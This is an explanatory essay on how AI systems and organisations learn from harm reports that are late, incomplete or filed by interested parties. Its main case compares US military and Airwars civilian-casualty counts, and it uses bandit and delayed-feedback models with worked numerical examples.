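# Learning from harm reports that are late, disputed or filed by interested parties

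## What it means for a system to learn from harm reports

Some AI systems, and the organisations that run them, change their behaviour in response to harm their earlier actions caused. A company may stop using an automated route for customer requests after complaints. An air force may rewrite a procedure after civilians die in a strike. Both are responding to a harm signal, which is any report or estimate of harm that a system uses to change its later behaviour. Harm signals usually come from people rather than from direct measurement. These people often work from partial evidence months after the event, and some have a stake in the result.

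Air strikes are an unusually well-recorded case, because armed forces and independent monitoring groups publish very different counts of civilians killed in the same campaigns. Monitoring groups, such as Airwars, record civilian harm from public and local sources. But the difficulty is general, and it starts with how a report of harm leads to a change in behaviour.

### The feedback loop

A system recommends or takes an action, and harm may follow. Someone such as a victim, relative, journalist or member of staff then reports it. The report opens an incident, which is one event in which somebody alleges harm, whatever anyone later decides about it. An assessor weighs the report and confirms the harm, rules it out or leaves the case unresolved. This decision becomes a label, which in machine learning is the answer paired with an example in a dataset so that a model can learn to reproduce it.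 Finally, the system changes according to an update rule, which sets how far a given piece of evidence shifts its behaviour.

Information about a harm can be lost at every step. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in which image-recognition software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. A commander called in the attack, which killed two men. A third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He made a claim of harm, which the US military rejected. A label based on that rejection would have been "no civilian harm". The Pentagon opened a second review after journalists investigated, but it never released the results, so that review would have yielded no public label.

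The loop also limits what anyone can find out, because a system receives results only for the option it chose. Working out which option is best under that restriction is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, gives everyday examples, such as whether a customer reopens a support ticket. The restriction makes mistakes caused by false reports hard to correct. If false reports drive a system away from a good option, it stops using that option and receives no new evidence about it.

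*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard version of this problem with delays. In each of *T* rounds, the learner picks one option, incurs a loss, and learns the size of that loss some rounds later. Researchers score the learner by its regret, which is its expected total loss minus the expected total loss from using the single best option in every round.

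### True harm and reported harm

Four quantities describe each use of an option *a*:

- *Y* is the true harm, 1 if the use caused harm and 0 if it did not.
- *R* is the report as it reaches the system after any assessment, again 1 for harm and 0 for none.
- *D* is the delay between the use and the arrival of *R*. If no report ever comes, *D* is infinite.
- *S* is the reporter, the person or body behind *R*.

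The operator cares about the true harm rate, P(*Y* = 1 | *a*), the probability that a use of option *a* causes harm. The system cannot calculate that rate, because *Y* never enters its records. After waiting *w* days it can calculate only the share of harm among the reports that have come in:

P(*R* = 1 | *a*, *D* ≤ *w*)

The two figures agree if every report is accurate and if harmful and harmless uses are equally likely to have produced a report by day *w*. If either condition fails, the figures can differ widely, and the system will still adjust to the second.

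*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) models this mismatch formally. Each use of an option produces an outcome and a reporting delay, which may depend on each other in any way. The delay may be infinite, so some outcomes are never reported, but regret still counts every use. In one example, an option succeeds half the time, but only its failures are reported, immediately, so its reports average zero. Another option succeeds slightly less often, and all its results arrive after a long delay. Once both options have returned enough reports, one elimination method from earlier work discards the better option with high probability. Harm reporting can produce the opposite error, where an option looks perfectly safe because its harmful results are never reported.

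### Late, incomplete, or shaped by the reporter

Lateness means that *D* is long compared with the time in which the system must act. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the damage is modest because the learner catches up. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) credits Joulani and colleagues with showing that, when outcomes follow fixed probabilities, delay only adds a penalty to regret. With harm reports, however, the delay often depends on the outcome, since a harmless use needs no inquiry and a harmful use may need a long one. The recent record therefore looks cleaner on any given day than it will a year later.

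Missing reports can make an option look safer than it is. Suppose an option causes harm in 200 of 1,000 uses, and the record includes all 800 harmless uses but only half of the harmful ones. The record then shows harm in 100 of 900 uses, or about 11 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The recorded rate would still be about 11 per cent with a million uses. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", but it can also be called outcome-dependent missingness, because the chance that a use goes unrecorded depends on whether it caused harm.

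Sometimes no method can make up for missing results using the records alone. Han constructs situations in which every option has the same share of results that never come back, and which differ only in which option's hidden results are the good ones. The visible records follow the same pattern in all of them, so the data cannot show which option is better. Any method's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of uses in at least one of these situations.

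A prompt and complete record can still mislead if its content was influenced by who filed it, so that *R* depends on *S* as well as on *Y*. An interested party is a reporter who gains or loses by what the report says. Such a reporter may be biased towards "no harm" (an operator assessing its own actions) or towards "harm" (a claimant who stands to receive compensation, or an adversary who wants the operator to stop). The bias tends to have the same direction in each case, so further reports from the same source repeat it. An interested party can also cause the other two faults by delaying a report or never filing it.

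Ordinary random error is milder than any of these because it averages out. Suppose assessors miscount deaths with a typical error of three per incident and no tendency to count too high or too low. The typical error in the average is then 0.3 across 100 incidents and 0.03 across 10,000.

Random errors in yes-or-no labels shift the recorded rate of harm, even when averaged over many reports. If a fraction *f* of labels flip at random, from harm to no harm and the reverse, a true rate *h* is recorded as *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*h*. With one label in ten flipped, true rates of 20 and 10 per cent become 26 and 18 per cent. The higher rate still appears higher, and anyone who knows *f* can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the recorded rate and dividing by 1 − 2*f*.

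Yuan tested this correction on a small language model that sorted banking queries, with simulated feedback and one training run per flip rate. Yuan measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. With clean feedback, the error was 0.026.

| Share of feedback flipped | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
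| 10% | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| 30% | 0.214 | 0.068 |

That result depends on two conditions. First, the learner has to average over the errors rather than memorise them. When Yuan let training run to the end at the 30 per cent rate, accuracy fell to 73 per cent, below the model's starting accuracy of 85 per cent. Second, the flip rate has to be known and the same for every option. If reports about one option are wrong more often than reports about another, the order of the options can reverse, and the error no longer counts as ordinary.

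### Three things that can change

"The system learns" can describe three quite different events.

In the most literal sense, a system learns from harm reports when engineers retrain its model on harm labels, which changes the model's parameters. Retraining needs many labels, each linked to the input and output it applies to, and the way those labels were selected affects what the model learns. Yuan compared two ways of using the same 5,000 logged interactions. A model trained only on answers with confirmed success, which Yuan describes as common practice, reached 90.5 per cent accuracy, while a model that also learned from the failures reached 93.1 per cent. The gap was wider among answers given with at least 95 per cent confidence, where the first model was wrong about 6 per cent of the time and the second about 1.4 per cent.

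People can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its thresholds after a review, for instance by having it flag only objects it detects with at least 80 per cent confidence. One well-documented case may be enough to justify that. The reviewers then judge what the case means, and any bias they have can affect that judgement.

An organisation can also learn by changing its procedures, such as who must sign off, how old a piece of intelligence may be, or what training staff receive. The software may stay the same. This kind of learning can use information about what caused the harm, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. For example, a finding that staff ignored a warning about old data suggests a remedy.

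### What is public about military software

Decision-support software gathers data and proposes options, and people decide. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies machine learning to surveillance imagery. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the air campaign that began in February 2026.

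Models are retrained, but the public accounts describe correcting how they identify objects in images. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) described a "train AI" button that analysts could press when the software mislabelled a palm tree as a person. The tool then saved the surrounding video frames, staff relabelled them, and developers returned a retrained model in about a day. During one deployment in Africa, developers retrained the model six times in five days. Defense One (2024) similarly reported plans for a labelling contract worth more than $700 million to help models recognise objects in satellite images. Such labels record whether the object in the frame was a person, but not whether a strike harmed a civilian.

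Public sources also describe people adjusting the system, again for technical performance. C4ISRNET's article mentions a slider that let operators choose how confident the software had to be before it alerted them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where soldiers noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. The system can also store data on the results of strikes, in the form of battle damage assessments. It is not publicly known whether anyone has retrained a model or changed a threshold because of a civilian-harm finding.

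There is some reason to doubt that a targeting system such as the US military's Maven could learn from reports of civilian harm. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets that night, and the military later acknowledged his death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Airwars had also reviewed hundreds of the military's harm assessments and found none that examined the targeting technology. Han's model allows for reports that identify the option the learner chose but not the occasion on which it chose it. In al-Rawi's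 case even the option is missing, so nobody can attribute the harm to the software's output. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, so outsiders cannot supply the link either.

Learning by the organisation is the only one of the three that US law plainly requires. The Defense Department must have a policy for developing and sharing lessons from civilian casualties. In 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions for this, including a common data platform for civilian harm. The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), found real progress up to February 2025, with the platform on course to open that October. Officials then proposed major changes to the plan. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended the platform's funding and lost or reassigned many of the staff.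 The department had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline, and the inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy.

The inquiry into the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how slowly findings can reach people outside an investigation. The attack killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. In March three members of Congress, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, asked the Pentagon what role AI had played in the campaign. In a letter dated 13 July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) complained that Congress still had no findings, although investigators had reportedly submitted their report in April. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that the latest reporting pointed to commanders who bypassed warnings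 about outdated intelligence. If that account is right, the lesson is about procedure, and retraining an image model would not fix the failure. The Pentagon may have changed its practice internally since then, but outsiders cannot tell.

### A running example

In this invented example, an organisation has two procedures for the same task, A and B, and uses each 1,000 times. A causes harm in 100 uses and B in 60, but the organisation does not know this. It has only its records, which list each use as confirmed harm, cleared (someone decided that no harm occurred) or unresolved (nobody has confirmed harm or ruled it out).

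| Procedure | Uses | True harm (hidden from the organisation) | Confirmed | Cleared | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| B | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 932 | 20 |

B is the better procedure. Using A instead adds 0.04 to expected regret per use, or an expected 40 more harmful uses in every 1,000. An organisation that ranked the two by confirmed harm would choose A.

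## How military and monitoring-group casualty counts are made, and how far apart they are

Different bodies tally the harm from an air campaign under different rules, and nobody has a record of the true harm like the column in the running example. For the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* estimates 8,220 to 13,294 civilian deaths and records that the military has confirmed 1,437. Much of that difference depends on what each body does between hearing of an incident and adding it to a total.

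### How the US military makes its count

A civilian casualty case can start inside or outside the armed forces, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study that Congress required. Inside the forces, a pilot or imagery analyst may spot a civilian in the rubble, or analysts may compare the scene with the pre-strike estimate and find unexpected damage. Outside reports come from residents, journalists, social media and monitoring groups.

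The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) sets out what should happen next. (The Defense Department now uses that name.)

1. Staff check that the report gives a date, a time and a specific location, some sign of harm, and some sign that US forces may have caused it. If details are missing, they should try to get them from the source.
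2. An initial review compares the report with records of US operations near that place and time. If the reviewers find no operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend closing the case.
3. If they do find one, a unit that took no direct part in the event assesses whether it harmed civilians. The assessors can use planning data, aerial video, intelligence, witness accounts, news reports and material from monitoring groups.
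4. A commander approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. New information can reopen a closed case.

Assessors are supposed to accept a report if it is "more likely than not" that US operations killed or injured civilians. Officials told McNerney and colleagues at RAND that this means a probability of 51 per cent. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and studied a random sample from more than 3,000 assessments and related records. They found that assessors often required stronger evidence than this standard calls for, especially after strikes on buildings. Assessors tended to reject a report if military video showed no casualties, even though the video could not show people inside a building.

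In March 2017, US forces struck a school in Raqqa, Syria, believing that about 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. In its first assessment, the military rejected reports of civilian deaths because none of its images confirmed them. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people and found that civilians had been living in the school and that only a few had survived. The military reversed its finding after Human Rights Watch passed on its evidence.

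The 51 per cent rule can also distort a total when assessors apply it exactly as written. Suppose that each of 100 reports has a 40 per cent chance of being true. The best estimate is 40 harmful incidents, but assessors following the rule would accept none of the reports. If each report had a 70 per cent chance of being true, they would accept all 100, though only about 70 are true. A rule for settling single cases therefore undercounts harm where evidence is thin, as it often is after a strike on a building in territory that investigators cannot enter.

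### How Airwars makes its count

Airwars works mainly from what other people have published. According to its *Methodology*, researchers check local-language news and social media every day, including residents' groups, pages that commemorate the dead, and videos of strikes. Under its *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026), a case begins when a researcher finds a claim of harm with a specific date and place. The researcher then looks for every other public source on the same claim and archives them all under one code.

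A second team turns this material into an assessment. They write an account of the event, record the lowest and highest numbers of dead and injured, note which armed force the sources blame, and try to locate the site on satellite images. Each assessment goes through at least three rounds of review. Airwars then gives the incident a grade. Its totals for Iraq and Syria show how much the grades matter:

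| Grade | Meaning | Deaths | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | An armed force has accepted responsibility, or at least two credible sources report harm and a strike nearby is likely or confirmed | 8,220–13,294 | 1,538 |
| Weak | Only one source reports the harm | 2,391–2,815 | 434 |
| Contested | Sources blame different forces | 7,870–12,564 | 778 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, another force was probably responsible, or there was probably no civilian harm | 696–1,083 | 233 |

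The headline estimate includes only the top row, so it leaves out more than half of the deaths that local sources attributed to the coalition. It includes every incident the military has accepted, so it overlaps with the military's tally by design.

### Who counts as a civilian

Airwars and the Department of War have similar written definitions of whom to count. Airwars counts non-combatants who were "taking no active part in hostilities". The Department of War counts civilians whom the law of war protects, and leaves out those who lost that protection by joining the fighting. It also excludes its own personnel and the contractors who support its operations.

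The larger difference is who applies the definition, and with what information. The department's report for 2025 recorded no civilian casualties from US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that those attacks killed more than 120 civilians that year. Both sides agree that people died, but a single decision about the status of the dead can remove a whole campaign from a count. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists", while a senior officer reportedly told a classified briefing that some of those in the first boat may have been victims of human trafficking.

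The tallies also differ in whose weapons they cover. The department's annual report counts only harm from weapons that US forces operated. The coalition in Iraq and Syria publishes a joint figure without saying which member caused which deaths. Airwars' total for that campaign also covers the whole coalition.

### The case for each count

The military has information that no outsider can get, including where its aircraft flew and what they aimed at, and it may have intelligence on who was inside a building. The Department of War argues that interviews and media reports can be incomplete or wrong on their own, and that its assessors must also watch for deliberate disinformation. Its procedure also allows earlier findings to be corrected. After civil society groups sent new information about a 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, assessors re-examined the footage with new methods and conducted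 more interviews. They added a teenage boy to the two deaths already acknowledged, but only some seven years after the strike.

Monitoring groups have particular trouble with attribution, or working out whose weapon caused the harm. In Syria, sources might blame both coalition and Russian aircraft for the same attack. The problem is growing in Somalia, where the government has new foreign partners such as Turkey, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. In August 2024 Airwars added a category for unknown international forces there. Requiring two sources gives limited protection against misattribution, because two outlets may repeat the same original post.

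Fighters may also be recorded as civilians. A local post may give a dead man's name and photograph without saying whether he fought, and his relatives or an armed group may prefer to call him a civilian. Airwars removes people it can show to be combatants, but acknowledges that it often cannot verify claims further. Even the identity of well-known militants can be uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* lists two men, Abdulraouf al-Dahab and Said al-Shihri, who were each reported killed on four occasions by local or official sources.

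The monitors' strongest argument is that people on the ground can see harm that aircraft miss. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases from US operations in Afghanistan in 2010 in which ground investigators found civilian casualties. Assessments from aerial video had missed the casualties in 19 cases. Monitors also publish enough detail for others to check their work, including the names of 3,757 victims in Iraq and Syria.

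The military has relied on claims from monitoring groups. Airwars' *Interim better practice recommendations* (2019) describes the group as the main source of claims for the coalition against Islamic State. Airwars' referrals had led to more accepted cases than those from any other source except the military's own reports.

### The size of the gap

The table below compares the totals. All figures for Iraq, Syria and Somalia, including the official totals, come from Airwars' pages as they stood in about December 2025. For Yemen in 2025, the official figure is based on assessments completed by 1 February 2026, and the monitors' figure comes from Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

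| Campaign | Airwars: deaths (incidents) | Official: deaths (incidents) | Airwars' figure as a multiple of the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, from August 2014 | 8,220–13,294 (1,538) | 1,437 (342) | 5.7 to 9.3 |
| Somalia, from 2007 | 91–167 (37) | 5 (5) | 18 to 33 |
| Yemen, March to May 2025 | at least 224 (at least 30) | 153 (3) | at least 1.5 |

The official total for Iraq and Syria has changed little in recent years. It was 1,417 in February 2022, according to *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022), an analysis by Airwars. In August 2026 the department's annual report added eight deaths from a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq. Those eight and the boy at El Burr make up the nine deaths from earlier years that *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) describes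 as newly acknowledged.

In Yemen, by contrast, one report greatly changed the ratio. Until the department accepted the 2025 cases, Airwars listed 13 official deaths there since 2002, against its own estimate of 443 to 642, which leaves out 2013 to 2017. Adding the 153 deaths from those cases raises the official total to 166. A system that took its harm signal from the official tally would have recorded a twelvefold increase when the report came out, although the true number of deaths had not changed.

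McNerney and colleagues compared estimates of civilian deaths for 2019. In Syria the US military reported 21, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118. In Afghanistan the military reported 108 and the outside estimate was 559. The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the Syrian estimates came from Airwars and the Afghan one from the United Nations mission in Kabul, whose staff often interviewed witnesses in person. The military figure for Syria also covers only harm by US forces, while the outside estimates cover the whole coalition. RAND had no independent measure of the truth, so the figures show how far apart the two sides were but not how wrong each was.

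Military and monitoring-group counts have remained far apart even where groups have done fieldwork. For the 2017 battle for Raqqa, the coalition accepted 240 civilian casualties, including 178 deaths, from 38 incidents. McNerney and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 774 to 1,600 casualties from a consortium led by Amnesty International and Airwars. The consortium used satellite images, local reports and three months of work on the ground.

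Other monitors' figures for Yemen are fairly close to those of Airwars. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilians killed in 339 US strikes between 15 March and 6 May 2025. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) documented 213 deaths in 46 incidents, but over a longer period that began in December 2023. Monitors can draw on the same local reports, so we should expect some agreement.

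### Comparing the counts incident by incident

Two tallies can differ because they include different incidents or because they give different death tolls for the same incident. Assessors need better ways to count the dead when the tolls differ, but omitted incidents need a different remedy, because the organisation learns nothing from them.

The 2025 campaign in Yemen allows a direct comparison, because the department listed each incident it accepted.

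| Incident in 2025 | Official deaths | Airwars' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3–4 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | at least 84 |
| Saada detention centre, 28 April | 68 | 68 |
| All other incidents | none accepted | at least 69, in at least 27 incidents |
| **Total** | **153** | **at least 224** |

The figure of 69 is Airwars' minimum total minus its lowest tolls for the three accepted incidents. Those three account for only two of the 71 deaths by which the totals differ, and the other incidents account for the rest. In Sanaa, the official toll was higher than the one in Airwars' first assessment.

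The official tally contains about 68 per cent of the deaths in Airwars' minimum count but only 10 per cent of the incidents. The three accepted incidents were very large, while the rest killed between two and three people on average. The share of incidents matters more to an organisation that wants to know what went wrong and how often, because a procedure that repeatedly kills two or three people may never appear in its records.

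The Department of War was still assessing 15 other incidents, all reported by non-governmental organisations, so some of the missing incidents may yet be added to the official tally. Even if all 15 are on Airwars' list, at least 12 more incidents on that list have no published outcome. The three accepted incidents do not include a strike on a family home in Saada on the night of 15 March 2025, where Airwars recorded at least ten civilian deaths, nine of them children. The department has not named the 15 cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether this strike is one of them.

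The close match between death tolls is weaker evidence than it seems. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military. The assessors did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and they used public reports alongside intelligence and imagery. Their tolls may therefore come partly from the same sources as Airwars' tolls. In Saada both the deaths and the injuries match: Airwars recorded 68 killed and at least 47 injured, and the department's table has 68 and 47. (The text beneath the table swaps the two numbers, but only the table's version adds up to the official total of 153.)

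Deaths in the three incidents were also unusually easy to count. The detention centre was believed to hold 115 people, mainly African migrants, and most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff. Middle East Eye reported that the dead there included first responders. Both places had a known group of occupants who were fairly clearly civilians. Agreement on these tolls does not show that Airwars is right about the smaller incidents.

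The test is rougher for Iraq and Syria. The military's accepted incidents average 4.2 deaths each, and Airwars' average 5.3 to 8.6. If the military had accepted all 1,538 incidents and counted each at its own average, its total would have been about 6,460. That would close roughly three-quarters of the gap with Airwars' lower estimate, but only about two-fifths of the gap with the upper one. The incidents the military did not accept are therefore a major cause of the difference, but disagreement over how many people died in each incident may matter as much.

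Coalition counts were also lower than local ones in individual cases. After strikes on Tabaqa, Syria, on 21 March 2017, the coalition accepted one death and one injury, while local people reported 10 to 20 deaths. A few days earlier, an American bomb had brought down a building in Mosul. The coalition accepted 105 civilian deaths there, while an Iraqi official said workers had removed 141 bodies.

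### Evidence from strike sites and military files

Comparing tallies cannot reveal harm that is missing from both. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closer to finding such harm by starting from strikes instead of allegations. For a 2017 investigation in the *New York Times Magazine*, they visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and systematically surveyed 103 of them in areas that Islamic State had recently lost. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* reports their main finding, that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. That implies an official rate of about one strike in 155.

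Khan and Gopal chose sites by location, so they could find deaths that nobody had reported. But they covered only a few areas and did not draw a random sample of the whole campaign. They also relied on survivors' memories and had to judge which air force had carried out each attack. Applying their rate of one in five to the 34,790 strikes the coalition declared in Iraq and Syria gives nearly 7,000, compared with 1,538 incidents in Airwars' main estimate. This is not an estimate of the true total, since the areas may not have been typical and one incident can involve several strikes, but it suggests that monitoring groups may also miss a good deal of harm.

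After a long lawsuit, the *New York Times* published more than 1,300 previously classified military assessments of alleged civilian harm in Iraq and Syria. Airwars took a sample of 91 incidents from December 2016 to October 2017 about which the coalition had asked it for more details, and matched 70 of them to the assessments. Airwars reported in Responsible Statecraft that the coalition had accepted three of the 70 and judged the other 67 "non-credible".

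The files also contained the reasons. In at least 18 cases, the coalition rejected the report before Airwars had answered its questions, and there was no sign that anyone reopened the file. In 15 cases, assessors closed the file instead of searching several possible areas. Only seven of the 70 went beyond the initial assessment, a series of yes-or-no questions in which a single "no" ended the case.

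One request concerned strikes on Mosul on 3 January 2017 that reportedly killed up to 22 people. The coalition asked how the casualties were divided among three neighbourhoods, and Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The assessors closed the case because there had been no coalition strikes in Mushayrifa, a different neighbourhood.

This sample probably overstates the overall rejection rate. The coalition had asked for help with these cases, so they were likely to be less clear than others. Airwars also chose the sample and had an interest in showing that the military had neglected its work. But the dates and reasons in the files come from the military, and closing a case before the answer arrived is a fault in the process whether or not the allegation was true.

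*In Search of Answers*, a larger study by Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, examines 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. It also draws on interviews with officers, officials and civil society experts. The Intercept reports that investigators visited the site in 16 per cent of the cases (about 36) and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent (about 49). They regularly interviewed military witnesses.

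These percentages describe investigations, which are usually more thorough than the quick assessments the military introduced from about 2014 to handle large numbers of reports. The study ends before the heaviest fighting in Mosul and Raqqa, and it cannot show how many incidents the military never investigated. Some sites are too dangerous to reach, and a finding made without a visit is not necessarily wrong. But without site visits, most investigators lacked the kind of evidence that had exposed the failures of aerial video in Afghanistan.

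### Where a case can drop out

A harmful strike has to pass through several stages before it appears in an official tally. The evidence above suggests five:

- **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm and report it. Aerial video often fails at this stage when the victims are inside a building.
- **Attribution.** Somebody has to connect the harm to the right armed force and the right strike. The Mosul case failed here because the assessors looked at the wrong neighbourhood.
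- **Recording.** The details of the harm and of the strike have to exist in a form that assessors can find. McNerney and colleagues learned that staff sometimes typed strike logs by hand and that some records were missing.
- **Receipt.** The evidence has to reach the assessors while they are still willing to consider it. In 18 of Airwars' 70 cases it came after they had made up their minds.
- **Acceptance.** The assessors have to decide that the evidence meets their standard. The Raqqa school failed at this stage until outside investigators supplied more.

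Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the chances that a truly harmful incident passes each stage, given that it has passed the stages before. The reporting rate *r*, here the share of harmful incidents that end up in the tally, is their product:

*r* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If each chance is 80 per cent, then *r* = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so about two-thirds of harmful incidents are not counted. Making one stage perfect raises the rate only to 41 per cent. To count 80 per cent of incidents, each stage would have to pass nearly 96 per cent of the incidents that reach it.

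The military has accepted 22 per cent as many incidents in Iraq and Syria as Airwars counts in its main estimate. Five stages that each pass 74 per cent of incidents would produce that result. The real losses surely vary more from stage to stage, and Airwars' own count contains errors in both directions, so this only illustrates how moderate losses compound. The model also covers only true harm. False allegations can pass through the same stages, and a more lenient standard at the last stage would let in more of both.

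A low reporting rate does more damage when it differs between options, and here it depends on the kind of strike. McNerney and colleagues cite a 2018 review by the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's central military staff, of 191 accepted incidents in Iraq and Syria. Military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them, yet outside reports supplied 58 per cent of the casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The RAND team attributes this to military sources being good at detecting small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but worse at detecting strikes on buildings, which tend to kill more people.

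A tally based only on military sources would therefore make strikes on buildings look safer than they are. In the running example, the organisation confirmed 40 of the 100 harmful uses of procedure A and 48 of the 60 harmful uses of procedure B, so the reporting rates were 40 and 80 per cent. A difference at just one of the five stages could produce this gap, if harm from A were half as likely as harm from B to pass that stage and equally likely to pass the other four.

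## Allowing for reports that arrive late

Some of the harm missing from a tally today will appear in it later. A late report does less damage than one that never comes, because the organisation can eventually correct its records. But it has to choose between procedures in the meantime, and late reports bias that choice towards the newest one.

### How long official findings take

US military findings on civilian deaths can take years to reach the public. In August 2026 the Department of War published its report on 2025, which acknowledged new deaths in five incidents.

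| Incident | Date of the harm | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Al Baghdadi, Iraq | 27 January 2018 | 8 years 6 months |
| El Burr, Somalia (one further death) | 1 April 2018 | 8 years 4 months |
| Sanaa, Yemen | 6 April 2025 | 16 months |
| Ras Isa port, Yemen | 17 April 2025 | 16 months |
| Saada, Yemen | 28 April 2025 | 15 months |

The median wait was about 16 months, but the two older cases pull the mean up to about 50. These waits include both the time to assess a case and the time to publish the result. Assessors had accepted the three Yemen strikes by 1 February 2026, within ten months of the first one, and the public then waited about six more months for the report. People inside the military could have used the findings during those six months, so the relevant delay is shorter for them than for the public.

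An official told The Intercept (2026) that the 15 open cases from Yemen were still under review in August, about 15 months after the campaign there ended. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) mentions three more in Somalia. The Department of War's report on 2024 listed eight claims of harm in Yemen as pending, and the department's next report gave no outcome for them.

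Five incidents are too few to show how delays are distributed. The list also leaves out the slowest recent cases, since a 2025 strike that takes five years to assess cannot appear in it before 2030. The department's tables give the date of each strike but not when somebody first reported the harm, so outsiders cannot work out the full distribution from them.

Online advertising has much better data on the same problem. Advertisers want to know which clicks lead to a "conversion", such as a purchase, which may come weeks later. In a widely studied log of about 16 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo, about 60 per cent of conversions came within a day, and the slowest took 30 days. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, change over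 time and often fit no standard curve. Reports of harm are handled by more people than records of purchases are, so there is little reason to expect their delays to be more regular.

### Why the newest procedure looks safest

A use with no reported harm may have been harmless, or the report may not have arrived yet. A system that counts every such use as harmless mislabels some harmful ones, which *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (Yang and Zhan, 2022) calls fake negatives. A newer procedure has more of them, because people have had less time to report its harm.

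Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) offers a way to calculate the effect. It estimates how long conversions take as well as how often they happen. If a click is older than the predicted delay and nothing has followed, the model treats it as a failure. If the click is recent, the model treats it as too early to call. Applied to harm, with delays that follow an exponential curve, the model gives:

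observed rate = true rate × (1 − e^(−*t*/*m*))

Here *t* is the time since the use and *m* is the mean delay. The exponential curve means that a harm nobody has yet reported is equally likely to come to light in any month, however long it has already waited. Suppose the mean delay is 12 months:

| Procedure | True harm rate | Time since use | Harm reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6% | 24 months | 5.2% |
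| New | 10% | 3 months | 2.2% |

The new procedure causes far more harm than the old one, but its reported rate of harm is less than half the old one's. It will keep looking safer until it is nearly ten months old. These figures are for the case where every use took place on the procedure's first day. If the organisation spread the uses evenly over each period, the typical use would be more recent, so the reported rates would fall to 3.4 and 1.2 per cent.

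Because harm reports can arrive late, an organisation that always switches to the procedure with the least reported harm will tend to choose whatever it introduced last. If it also replaces its procedures every few months, none of them will be in use long enough to acquire a bad record.

### Waiting longer

The simplest remedy is a longer waiting window, the time allowed for a report to arrive before the system treats a case as settled. If every harm is eventually reported and the mean delay is 12 months, a window of about 8 months is long enough for half of the harm to be reported, 28 months for 90 per cent and 36 months for 95 per cent. The drawback is the harm done during the wait. If the organisation uses the new procedure 1,000 times a year for those 36 months, about 120 more uses will cause harm than would have with the old one.

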